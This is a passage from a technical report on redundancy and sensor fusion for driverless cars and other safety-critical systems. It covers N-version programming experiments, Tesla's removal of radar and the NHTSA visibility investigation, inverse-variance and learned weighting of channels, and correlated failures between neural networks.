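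This extension gives the theoretical reason to prefer different sensors to copies of one sensor. The product of any two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares, so a camera-radar pair fails, on average, no more often than the average of the failure rates for two matched pairs, one of separately developed camera channels and one of separately developed radar channels. If the matched pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either. If one sensor is far better than the other, two channels using the better sensor may still fail less often than the mixed pair. The advantage of mixing also shrinks if both channels use networks trained on the same flawed labels, because the networks will tend to be error-prone on the same scenes.

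Negative correlation does occur in practice. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor. In some pairs of programs, a fault in one could only produce a wrong 1, while the matching fault in the other could only produce a wrong 0, so the two faults never caused errors at the same time. Other pairs of faults in the same project coincided far more often than chance would explain, mostly because of gaps in the teams' shared specification.

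Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch applied the idea to neural networks in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023). They trained 14 image classifiers with various internal designs and formed all 364 possible groups of three. They measured how much the members of each group relied on different pixels, as a proxy for using different methods. When groups averaged their members' scores, those that relied on more varied pixels tended to improve more on their best member. When the members voted instead, most groups did worse than their best member.

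This comparison is stricter than the one in the software experiments, which set the vote against the average program. It also somewhat favours the single classifier, since a designer may not know in advance which one will do best on unfamiliar images. On damaged images, such as photographs covered with water drops, the members' average accuracy predicted a group's improvement better than the variety of their pixels did. An attempt to force the members to use different pixels made training unstable, and accuracy reached only 63.7 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for a standard classifier.

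These results give Littlewood and Miller only weak support. The classifiers all saw the same camera image, so an image with too little information was hard for all of them. Rosales and colleagues also compared accuracy, which doesn't show directly whether joint failures were rarer than independence predicts. The stronger case for low covariance has always been for sensors that use different physics, and this experiment tested different networks instead.

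### How much of the benefit survives

In the Knight and Leveson experiment, the average program failed seven times in 10,000 cases, while the average majority vote of three programs failed 0.4 times, making the vote about 18 times more reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about 0.01 times in 10,000, so correlation made it fail more than thirty times as often. People who cite the experiment as proof that redundancy doesn't work leave out the 18-fold improvement. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean that N-version programming should never be used.

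Gains in other experiments vary widely. In the NASA follow-up, by Bishop's account, three programs voting together were about four times more reliable than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment, they were about 13 times more reliable, or 58 times if the voting system could also correct errors along the way. Littlewood and colleagues mention a project with professional programmers in which a second version caught about 70 per cent of the first one's failures. The second version was simpler in some respects, so it may also have cost less.

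These are averages, and a particular combination may do much worse. In the Knight and Leveson data, some three-program votes were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A buyer who picked one of the six programs that never failed would have gained nothing from voting. But nobody could have identified those six from the acceptance tests, because all 27 programs had passed them.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, put the usual gain from a diverse pair of programs at a factor of ten to a hundred. They recommend diversity for driverless cars on that basis, and advise engineers to estimate the correlation between failures from experimental data where possible.

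With neural networks, such an estimate can also go out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into normal sessions and attacks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent. But of about 170,000 test sessions, it misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly. If the same thing happened to a car's camera network, it might start missing objects that the lidar also misses. The camera and lidar together could then be less safe, even though the camera network had become more accurate.

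## The case for fewer sensors

A designer may want two channels even if they often fail together, as long as the second does no harm, but Tesla holds that it can. The company began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras alone.

Tesla announced in May 2021 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called radar one of the last "crutches" on the way to full autonomy a month earlier, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the technical reasons at a computer vision conference that June. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that he said the camera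 system had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise".

In October 2022, Tesla also removed the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with pulses of sound, and replaced them with a network that estimates from video which parts of the space around the car are occupied. New cars temporarily lost parking assistance, automatic parking and the feature that summons the car to its owner because the network wasn't ready to support them, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022). Tesla had similarly limited automatic steering to 75 mph after removing the radar, until May 2022.

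Musk made the argument in its most general form in August 2025. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had said that a lidar now costs $500 and asked why a carmaker would leave it out, as Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous* recounts. Musk answered that lidar and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", and asked which sensor takes precedence when they disagree with the cameras. His reply combines two arguments, and Karpathy has made considerably stronger ones.

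### A noisy sensor beside a good one

Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to a lorry. Their errors are independent and have typical sizes (standard deviations) σ₁ for the camera and σ₂ for the radar. A plain average of the two estimates has a typical error of

½√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If the camera's and radar's errors are independent, an equal-weight average of their readings has a larger error than the camera alone whenever the radar's error is more than about 1.7 times the camera's. If the radar's error is a hundred times the camera's, which is one way to read Karpathy's claim, the average's error is about 50 times the camera's.

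A competent engineer would give the radar less weight. The best weights are proportional to 1/σ², and they always make the typical combined error smaller than either sensor's. The AI entrepreneur Amir Husain made essentially this reply to Musk, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025). But if the radar's typical error is a hundred times the camera's, adding the radar reduces the error by only 0.005 per cent, and almost any mistake in the weights would cancel that improvement. Karpathy's decision makes sense if the ratio holds in all conditions. It probably doesn't, because in thick fog the camera's error may grow far beyond the radar's. The system then has to recognise that the camera has become the worse sensor and change the weights.

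Tesla's radar also measured height poorly, so a manhole cover or an overpass could produce a false obstacle, as InsideEVs explains. At the conference, Karpathy showed scenes in which a bridge or a parked truck confused the older software that used radar, while the camera-only version drove correctly. A blog post from the chip-design company Cadence points out that Karpathy was very unlikely to show a case where the radar version did better.

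Templeton (2022), in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*, reports that after Tesla removed the radar, many owners complained of more "phantom braking", in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Removing the radar should have reduced such false alarms. Owners' complaints are a poor measure of how often phantom braking happens, but they don't support the idea that radar was the main cause.

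In 2021, Musk objected to the poor radar then available, a much weaker claim than the one he made four years later about lidar and radar in general. In private messages to Electrek's editor that May, he agreed that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Waymo's cars now carry six high-definition radars.

### What a disagreement is worth

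Musk is right that two disagreeing channels don't show which one is wrong. A third channel doesn't always identify the faulty one either, since the computers on the Bilbao flight rejected the one good sensor. But a car can often choose a safe action without knowing which sensor to trust.

Suppose the radar indicates an obstacle and the camera indicates a clear road. Let q be the probability that the obstacle is real, H the harm of hitting it, and S the harm of slowing down for nothing. Slowing down is better when

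q × H > (1 − q) × S

If hitting the obstacle is a thousand times worse than slowing down needlessly, the car should slow whenever q is above about one in a thousand. For an emergency stop with a lorry close behind, S is much larger, so the car needs stronger evidence before it brakes. Musk's argument is strongest in that situation, where either choice could cause a crash.

With only one channel, the car doesn't get this warning. When its camera misses a pedestrian, the car can't distinguish the miss from an empty road. A lidar with independent errors would turn almost every such miss into a disagreement. The lidar's own errors would also cause disagreements, so the warning is useful only if the car can respond to it fairly often without causing too much danger or disruption. A driverless taxi can slow down or pull over. A driver-assistance system can alert the driver, which helps only if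 the alert comes early enough.

Tesla itself used disagreements between sensors to find errors. While preparing the training data for the camera-only system, its engineers wrote more than 200 triggers that flagged suspicious recordings, including one for inconsistency between the camera and the radar. They also ran the new network silently in customers' cars and compared its output with the radar and with what the driver did. According to TechTalks, the comparison was easier to use on recordings than on the road because software can run the video backwards and forwards, and people can check the result. Cars built without radar cannot provide that comparison.

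### The cost of another sensor

Karpathy's best argument is that each sensor adds work, whether or not its data is noisy. According to Templeton's account of a 2022 interview, Karpathy said that every added sensor needs calibration, software and a supply chain, and that engineers have to adapt the software when the part changes. The sensors' clocks also have to match. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in a twentieth of a second, so a timing error of that size could make one stationary lorry appear at two different distances.

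The previous section's formula shows when this extra machinery is worth having. Suppose the car brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian, and let f be the chance that a fault in the added machinery causes a miss. If f is small, the miss rate with two channels is about

p² + ρp(1 − p) + f

If p is one in a thousand and the error correlation ρ is 0.1, the first two terms add up to about one in 10,000. The second sensor then reduces misses as long as f is below about nine in 10,000, which is easy to achieve. If the camera improves until it misses only one pedestrian in a million, f has to stay below about nine in ten million. The case for removing sensors therefore gets stronger as the camera improves, provided it improves in fog and glare as well as in clear weather.

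Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, told Templeton that more sensors mean more work and more noise, but that these problems are solvable and the benefit is worth the effort. A robotaxi earns fares all day, so Zoox can spread the cost of its sensors over many rides, which a company selling family cars can't do.

Karpathy also argued that data from a large fleet matters more than additional sensors. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to put in every car, so if it sells 500,000 cars, all of them collect training data. A competitor with a few lidar-equipped test cars gets far less. This was a good commercial reason in 2021, but it has weakened as lidar has become cheaper. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens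 Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the carmaker Rivian now puts the cost of lidar at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle.

Weinberger also expects diminishing returns from more data, because some situations occur only once. More video also can't recover what the camera didn't record, which is Waymo's main argument for additional sensors. Even in a clear image, a network that has to infer distance can misjudge it, whereas lidar measures distance directly. Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR develops a different kind of camera system, says a network could confuse an adult 50 metres away with a child 25 metres away, since both may take up about the same amount of the picture.

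### Damaged inputs and duplicate labels

Experiments outside driving support the claim that an additional input can make a model worse. *Redundancy-Adaptive Multimodal Learning for Imperfect Data* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares models on two datasets of pictures paired with text, one about food and one about news. A model trained on complete pairs of picture and text did worse than single-input models in some tests with damaged or missing inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, this happens because the network doesn't learn the same information from both inputs. If the picture already shows that a dish is soup, training does little to make the network learn this from the text as well. When the picture is damaged, the network can't fall back on the text, even though the text contains the answer.

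Such a network treats its inputs as complementary, in this report's terms, although the data would have allowed it to treat them as redundant. This is a danger for any car that fuses its sensors early. But it is a fault of the training, and Chen and colleagues proposed a method to correct it. A single-input model is also safe only from damage to the inputs it doesn't use, and it has no other input to rely on if its own is damaged.

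*Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, March 2026) seems at first to support Tesla more directly. The study examined objects that appear in two overlapping cameras and so have two labels in the training data. When one camera showed much more of the object than the other, Zhou and colleagues deleted the label from the worse view, then trained an object detector on the remaining labels. Their accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half.

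On a small dataset of ten scenes, deleting labels raised the score for three pairs of cameras, from 0.66 to 0.70, 0.64 to 0.67 and 0.53 to 0.55. The other three pairs stayed about level. On Argoverse 2, a much larger dataset, the score fell at every setting they tried:

| Labels deleted | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.640 |
| 4.1% | 0.630 |
| 5.0% | 0.622 |
| 5.9% | 0.618 |
| 6.8% | 0.617 |
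| 7.7% | 0.605 |
| 8.6% | 0.604 |

Zhou and colleagues describe these scores as close to the baseline. The losses are small, but the score falls with every additional deletion, so the larger dataset provides no evidence that removing duplicates improves detection. One possible cause is that an object remains visible in the picture after its label is removed, which would teach the detector to ignore it.

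The study also removed labels rather than sensors. Only its lidar experiment comes closer to testing whether a car needs both camera and lidar. The two sensors mostly duplicated each other for objects near the car, and discarding the nearby lidar data hardly changed the detections. Discarding it could save computing time while both sensors work. However, a car whose camera fails would need that data, and the experiment didn't test that case.

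### Tesla's record in poor visibility

A camera-only car has to use its cameras alone to detect when they have stopped working well. Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" to do this when it began removing radar. Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether the system works.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes as of 18 March, including one that was fatal and two that caused injuries. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla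 began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash, and estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The agency has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the step required before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is checking whether six more crashes are related, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

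These findings are the best evidence against the contention argument. A radar might have detected some of the vehicles that the cameras missed, and the disagreement would have been a reason to slow down or alert the driver. NHTSA hasn't established that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Tesla's older radar might also have failed to distinguish a stopped car from a bridge.

Tesla's cars have some redundancy because their cameras' views overlap. When software in some cars failed to detect a blocked camera in the pillar between the doors, Tesla argued in its recall notice, *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, that the other cameras made lane changes safe without the blocked one. This is plausible for mud on one lens, but fog affects all the cameras at once. The driver is another channel, but an imperfect backup in the same conditions because glare and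 fog also impair human eyes.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026), NHTSA asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it called particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The request doesn't describe the document's contents, and the title alone proves little.

Darkness is a separate problem. On 3 October 2026, Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. Potter reports that he said they still stopped at night because the company was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Musk maintained that cameras can see very well in the dark when the AI uses a "photon count", which roughly means the network reads the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture.

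Raw measurements may help, but they can't remove the randomness of light. Suppose a patch of tarmac sends 10,000 photons to the camera, and a kitten of the same size sends 2 per cent more. The difference is 200 photons, and the count varies randomly by about 100 (the square root of 10,000). With a quarter of the light, the difference and the random variation are both about 50, and the kitten is hard to distinguish from noise. The software can add up light for longer, but the car and the kitten may both move in that time. Lidar depends much less on this contrast, though a small, distant animal may reflect only a few of its pulses.

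### Comparing the fleets

NHTSA's count of nine crashes can't be compared with Waymo's estimate of 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, because the count covers one suspected defect and isn't a crash rate. In a July letter, the agency asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which the agency would need to calculate a rate.

The count may also be too low. NHTSA found that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office added in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so Tesla's safety statistics may omit some of the worst cases.

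Complete figures still wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors. Most Teslas using FSD have a driver who is supposed to correct the software's mistakes. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in a thousand of them. The car crashes once in a million miles. If the software becomes ten times better but the driver relaxes and misses one in a hundred, the crash rate stays the same. Waymo's cars have no driver, but they use detailed maps and operate in areas the company has chosen. Tesla's robotaxis are a closer match, but a fleet that stops at 11 p.m. avoids some of the hours hardest for its cameras.

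A benefit that appears only in bad conditions is also hard to detect in crash totals. Suppose a tenth of crashes happen in poor visibility and radar would prevent half of those. Adding radar would then reduce the total by only 5 per cent. A comparison of two fleets, identical except for radar and driven the same distance, would need about 6,000 crashes in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If the comparison counted only crashes in poor visibility, it would need about 50 in the fleet without radar.

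Tesla's change in 2021 came fairly close to such an experiment, since the same models drove on the same kinds of road with and without radar. According to Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*, the company says the cars without radar kept or improved their safety ratings. But the software changed along with the sensors, and standard rating tests probably include little dust or low sun. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests in reduced visibility from before or after the change. The answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them.

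## The case for learned weighting of channels

Supporters of learned weighting would let a single model take input from every channel and learn from examples how much each should count in current conditions. The camera could then dominate in daylight and count for almost nothing in fog, without an engineer writing a rule for fog. This approach doesn't require one sensor to always take precedence, as Musk assumed when he asked which one does.

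### The best weights for two noisy measurements

The idea builds on inverse-variance weighting, the rule from the previous section that gives each sensor a weight proportional to 1/σ². Suppose a camera puts a lorry 52 metres away with a typical error σ₁ of 2 metres, and a radar puts it 49 metres away with a typical error σ₂ of 1 metre. If the errors are independent and neither sensor reads too high or too low on average, the camera's best weight is

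w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

This comes to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the radar. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 49 = 49.6 metres. Its variance is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so its typical error is about 0.89 metres, slightly smaller than the radar's.

If fog raises the camera's typical error to 10 metres, the camera's best weight falls to about 0.01 and the combined error stays just under 1 metre. With the old weight of 0.2, the error would be about 2.15 metres. Ernst (2006), writing about the human senses, says redundant information has two advantages, that one sense can substitute for another and that the combined estimate can be more reliable than either. In this example, the extra reliability reduces the error by 11 centimetres in clear weather, while updating the weights in fog avoids more than a metre of error.

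People seem to update their weights in roughly this way. In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge that they could both see and feel. Ernst and Banks had predicted the weights by first measuring how precise each sense was on its own. When the picture was clear, sight was about twice as precise as touch and dominated the judgement. As they added visual noise, the judgements shifted towards touch by about the predicted amount. The noise level changed at random between trials, so the weights must have changed within the one second that each ridge was displayed. However, the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11 per cent, and Ernst and Banks suggested that people might disregard one sense if the gap were larger.

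*Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, a later study, states that the rule assumes the estimates are right on average and their noise is independent and normally distributed. A frozen angle-of-attack vane violates the first assumption because its reading is steady but wrong. A system that judged each sensor by the scatter of its readings would give the frozen vane nearly all the weight.

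### Averaging channels with correlated errors

Suppose n channels are equally noisy and every pair has error correlation ρ. Here ρ describes the size and direction of measurement errors, whereas in the formula for joint failures it described only whether each channel was wrong. The variance of the sum of the readings consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

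σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding channels shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The table uses ρ = 0.25 and sets one channel's variance and typical error to 1.

| Channels | Variance of the average | Typical error | Typical error if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
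| unlimited | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

Combining an unlimited number of these channels is only as accurate as combining four independent ones. Equal weights are already the best fixed weights because the channels are interchangeable. A network can do better only by using information that the formula leaves out, such as signs in the data that one channel is unusually bad at the moment. If every channel has the same error at the same time, there is no better channel to favour.

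When sensors differ in accuracy, correlation between their errors can make the weaker one useless. The camera's best weight is proportional to σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂, which is zero at a correlation of 0.5 given the clear-weather errors of 2 metres for the camera and 1 metre for the radar. Inverse-variance weighting would still give the camera a weight of 0.2, and the combined error would be 1.06 metres, slightly worse than the radar's alone. A network that estimates each channel's variance separately and then applies inverse-variance weighting will make this mistake. Learning the weights from errors in the combined answer can in principle avoid it, provided the training data contain the same correlation.

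### Three ways to learn the weights

One method is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty. Chen and colleagues used it to correct the fault described earlier, in which a network failed to learn from text what it could already get from a picture. The encoder for each input produces an estimate and a variance for each of 128 features, and the network combines the estimates by inverse-variance weighting. It weights each feature separately, so damage to part of the information in a picture doesn't have to reduce the weight given to the rest. The network isn't given correct variances, but adjusts them during training to reduce classification errors.

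Chen and colleagues also trained the network on examples with the picture or the text missing, which is the second method. This achieved little on its own. On the food dataset, a simple network that joined the two inputs was right 33 per cent of the time when given only the text, whether or not its training included missing inputs. Chen and colleagues' network, which they had also trained to classify the dish from each input separately so that the text encoder couldn't rely on the picture, reached 66 per cent. When they gave it both inputs but added heavy noise to the picture, accuracy was about 67 per cent, so the noisy picture helped very little but did no harm.

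The third method is to detect a corrupted input, discard it and fill in what is missing. Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Detect, Reject, Correct*, tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to push a square peg into a hole with a millimetre of clearance. The robot received colour and depth images, force readings from its wrist, and readings of its own position and speed. A network reconstructed each input from the combined information. If a reconstruction differed too much from the sensor's reading, the system dropped that sensor. The network was trained to keep its internal summary of the scene nearly the same with one input missing, so the robot could continue with the others.

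| Corrupted input | Success without correction | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.7% | not applicable |
| colour picture | 29.3% | 80.7% |
| depth image | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| force | 81.3% | 78.0% |

Correcting the force readings made the robot slightly worse, and Lee and colleagues suspect that it was largely ignoring force. But the force readings were still valuable as a backup. When they corrupted the depth image, a version built without force readings succeeded only 44.7 per cent of the time, even with correction. A designer who removed the force sensor because it seemed to add nothing in normal use would have lost much of the protection against a bad depth image.

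The data used to teach the network to represent the scene did not include these corruptions, which is encouraging for handling unfamiliar faults. But Lee and colleagues used corrupted examples to choose the detection thresholds, and only one sensor was faulty at a time. When several inputs looked suspicious, the system discarded the most unusual one, a rule that could fail if two sensors went wrong together.

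### Losing the camera in a driving scene

A car that combines camera and lidar can perform worse than one using lidar alone if the camera malfunctions. *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan's (2026) statement of his robotics research, reports that sensor failure and misalignment lower the scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in 3D panoptic segmentation. In this task, software assigns each lidar point to a category such as road or car, and separates one car from the next. The score reflects both how many objects the software finds and how accurately it outlines them.

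In *UP-Fuse*, Mohan, Drews and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reduces the damage by estimating how reliable each part of the camera image is. During training, they pair an image with a corrupted copy, which may be darker, foggy or completely black. A fixed encoder turns both into features, and the distance d between the two sets of features measures how much the corruption changed them. A small network learns to predict d from the corrupted copy alone, since there is no clean copy to compare it with on the road.

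The system then multiplies the camera features by e^(−d) and adds them to the lidar features, which it always uses at full strength. A predicted d of 0.1 keeps about 90 per cent of the camera signal, and a d of 3 keeps about 5 per cent. A separate step selects the camera features most relevant to each lidar location.

Mohan and colleagues compared the system with three rivals, which they retrained with the same simulated camera failures.

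| System | Built for lidar only | Camera and lidar | Camera lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

Without the camera, UP-Fuse scored 1.2 points below its own lidar-only version, while the rivals scored 4.2 to 5.0 points below theirs. This is fairer than comparing against the scores with both sensors, because much of the drop from those scores is unavoidable once the camera's information is gone. UP-Fuse's advantage is much smaller by that measure, with a loss of 7.0 points against 7.7 for IAL.

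A simpler remedy would be for the car to recognise a dead camera and switch to the lidar-only version of IAL. It would then score 77.0, better than any fused system in the last column. A completely black image is easy to recognise, so learned weighting is more useful for partial faults, where the right moment to switch is unclear and some of the image is still good.

Misalignment is one such fault. When Mohan and colleagues rotated the assumed position of the camera relative to the lidar by five degrees, IAL lost 8.3 points and UP-Fuse lost 4.4, though UP-Fuse still scored slightly higher than its lidar-only version. The 16-point end of Mohan's range probably comes from this test, since UP-Fuse beat its rivals by up to 12.6 points. None of the simulated faults in training had shifted the camera relative to the lidar, so UP-Fuse handled an unfamiliar fault fairly well. Mohan and colleagues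 credit the reliability estimates, but the network makes those estimates from the camera features alone, and a sharp image should still look reliable when it is misaligned. The step that selects relevant features may deserve some of the credit.

They also trained all four systems on daytime scenes and tested them at night. The other three fell 2.1 to 3.1 points below their lidar-only versions, while UP-Fuse stayed level with its own. UP-Fuse had some preparation for night, though, because its simulated faults included recolouring images to match photographs from Dark Zurich, which includes night scenes. The test set also had only 15 scenes.

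Adding simulated faults to the training without the reliability estimates lowered the system's score in normal conditions from 79.6 to 78.9, apparently because the network came to rely too little on the camera. Adding both raised the score to 80.7.

UP-Fuse protects only against camera faults. It has no corresponding estimate for lidar, and it uses lidar distances to place each part of the camera image. A bad lidar reading could therefore put good camera information in the wrong place, so that one fault damages both channels.

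### Hearing speech and reading lips

Audio-visual speech recognition combines sound with video of the speaker's mouth. Speech is a promising case for two channels because noise in a room doesn't affect the video. But "bat", "pat" and "mat" look almost the same on the lips, so if noise hides the first consonant, both channels are unclear about the same part of the word.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, keep the two channels separate until the last step. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recogniser, produces five transcripts from the sound, and a lip-reading program produces five from the video. A small language model takes all ten as input and generates the final transcript. Two further networks label each 0.4-second segment of sound and video as clean, noisy or mixed, and the language model uses those labels too.

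In a test with noisy sound and an object hiding the mouth half the time, Whisper alone got 25.8 per cent of words wrong and the lip reader 39.7 per cent. The language model reduced the error rate to 14.2 per cent, and adding the labels reduced it to 13.2 per cent. In a second test, with another voice as loud as the speaker's and video damaged in various ways, the rate fell from 26.7 per cent for Whisper alone to 11.3 per cent. Most of the benefit came from having two separate sets of transcripts, since the labels contributed only about a percentage point in the first test and less in the second.

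A fixed voting rule applied to the same ten transcripts in the first test got 22.0 per cent of words wrong, so the learned combination was clearly better than a vote. It was still far from the 4.5 per cent error rate possible for someone who knew the right answer and could pick words from any of the ten transcripts. Picking from the sound transcripts alone would give 13.7 per cent, and from the lip-reading ones alone 24.6 per cent. If the two channels lacked words independently, the combined rate would be the product of those figures, 3.4 per cent, so they lacked the same words somewhat more often than independence would suggest. This comparison is rough because word error rates also count extra words.

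When both channels are unclear, the language model can introduce errors of its own. In one failure, a speaker said "this is the best bat hotel in town". The lip reader's transcripts had "bad", "band", "bath", "pat" or "baton" before "hotel", while Whisper's had "bathroom" and "bath hotel". The language model wrote "bistro", which was in neither channel's transcripts. In another clip, "end of november" became "november and december". A language model's knowledge of likely sentences often repairs a transcript, but when the evidence is weak, it can also lead the model to insert words the speaker didn't say.

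The combined system did worst in languages where lip reading was poor. In German, with a babble of voices in the background, the word error rate was 55.7 per cent for Whisper alone, 96.6 per cent for the lip reader and 100.4 per cent for the combined system, which would have done better to ignore the lip reader. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because extra words count as errors. The combined system also did worse than Whisper alone in Arabic, Greek, Russian and, slightly, French, but better in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. These tests didn't use the clean and noisy labels, which might not have helped, because they describe damage to the video and a program can read lips badly even from a clear picture.

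### Faults outside the training data

The main objection to learned weighting is that a network learns which channel to favour from the faults in its training data, and the next fault may be different. For example, Kim and colleagues tested Auto-AVSR, a model that processes sound and lip movements together and that its developers had trained on babble. They added a language model to correct its output. The table gives the percentage of words wrong in each type of noise, with the mouth hidden half the time.

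| System | Babble | Another speaker | Music | Natural sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sound only | 40.0 | 36.5 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Auto-AVSR with correction | 18.9 | 39.0 | 17.4 | 18.1 |
| Separate transcripts with labels | 20.4 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

Auto-AVSR was the best of the three on babble, the noise it was trained on, and worse than audio alone on everything else. Some of that gap may come from Whisper being a stronger recogniser in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fusion. But a developer who tested only with babble would have concluded the joint model was the safest choice.

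Defenders of learned weighting can reply that fixed rules also fail on faults their designers didn't foresee, as the comparison logic did on the Bilbao flight. Training can include a wide range of faults, and a reconstruction-based detector doesn't need a list of them. The peg-insertion and misalignment results give these arguments some support. However, an engineer can read a fixed rule and work out that two matching frozen vanes will outvote a good one, while finding the equivalent weakness in a trained network usually takes a test that happens to trigger it.

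A joint model is also a single point of failure. If the shared network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 because of a flaw in its training, better sensors can't bring the miss rate below that. Kim and colleagues keep the channels separate for longer, which leaves transcripts that another program could check, but the language model that combines them can still make a good transcript worse. Learned weighting also can't restore information that a fault before fusion has removed from every channel.

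The best reply to the objection that the joint model is a single point of failure is to add a check outside it, as BMW does with the separate channels in its traffic-jam system. But the safety of a pedestrian who appears only faintly in every channel still depends on the joint model.

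## How often sensors and their networks fail together

Combining channels by a vote, an average or a trained network helps less when the channels tend to be wrong at the same time. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this tendency in 2021 using small image classifiers, which are far simpler than a driverless car's perception system. Their results are early evidence about networks and can't show how real sensors behave.

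### Two networks, one picture

They trained networks in pairs on two standard collections of small pictures, one of handwritten letters (EMNIST) and one of colour photographs of animals and machines (CIFAR10). The two networks in a pair could have the same or different training pictures, architecture (internal design) and method of choosing the random numbers a network starts from. This gives eight combinations, each run ten times. Every network trained on only half the available pictures, so that sharing pictures didn't give a pair's networks more of them to train on.

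| Training pictures | Error correlation, letters | Average accuracy, letters | Error correlation, photographs | Average accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Different | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Each row covers four combinations of architecture and starting method. Changing either one moved the correlation by no more than about 0.01, but this was a weak test of architecture because the alternative network had only one extra layer.

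Training the networks on different pictures lowered the correlation but didn't make joint failures rarer. By the earlier formula for a pair of channels, two letter networks trained on the same pictures both misread about 6.5 per cent of letters, eight times the rate expected from independent networks. When trained on different pictures, each network was less accurate, so both still misread about 6.5 per cent. For the photographs, joint failures rose from about 22 to 26 per cent.

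The correlation might arise because some pictures are hard for both networks, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by sorting the pictures into eight equal groups according to how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty fully explained the correlation and the groups captured difficulty well, the correlation within each group would be close to zero. In the most uncertain group it was still between 0.23 and 0.45. In the groups where the networks were most confident it was nearly 1, so when one network made a confident mistake, the other almost always made a mistake too. Those groups probably contain few errors, and some of those errors may come from mislabelled test pictures, which count as shared mistakes even if both networks were right.

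### Training networks to make different mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to reduce the correlation through training. Whenever network A misreads a training picture, their method adds a penalty of

−log(1 − q)

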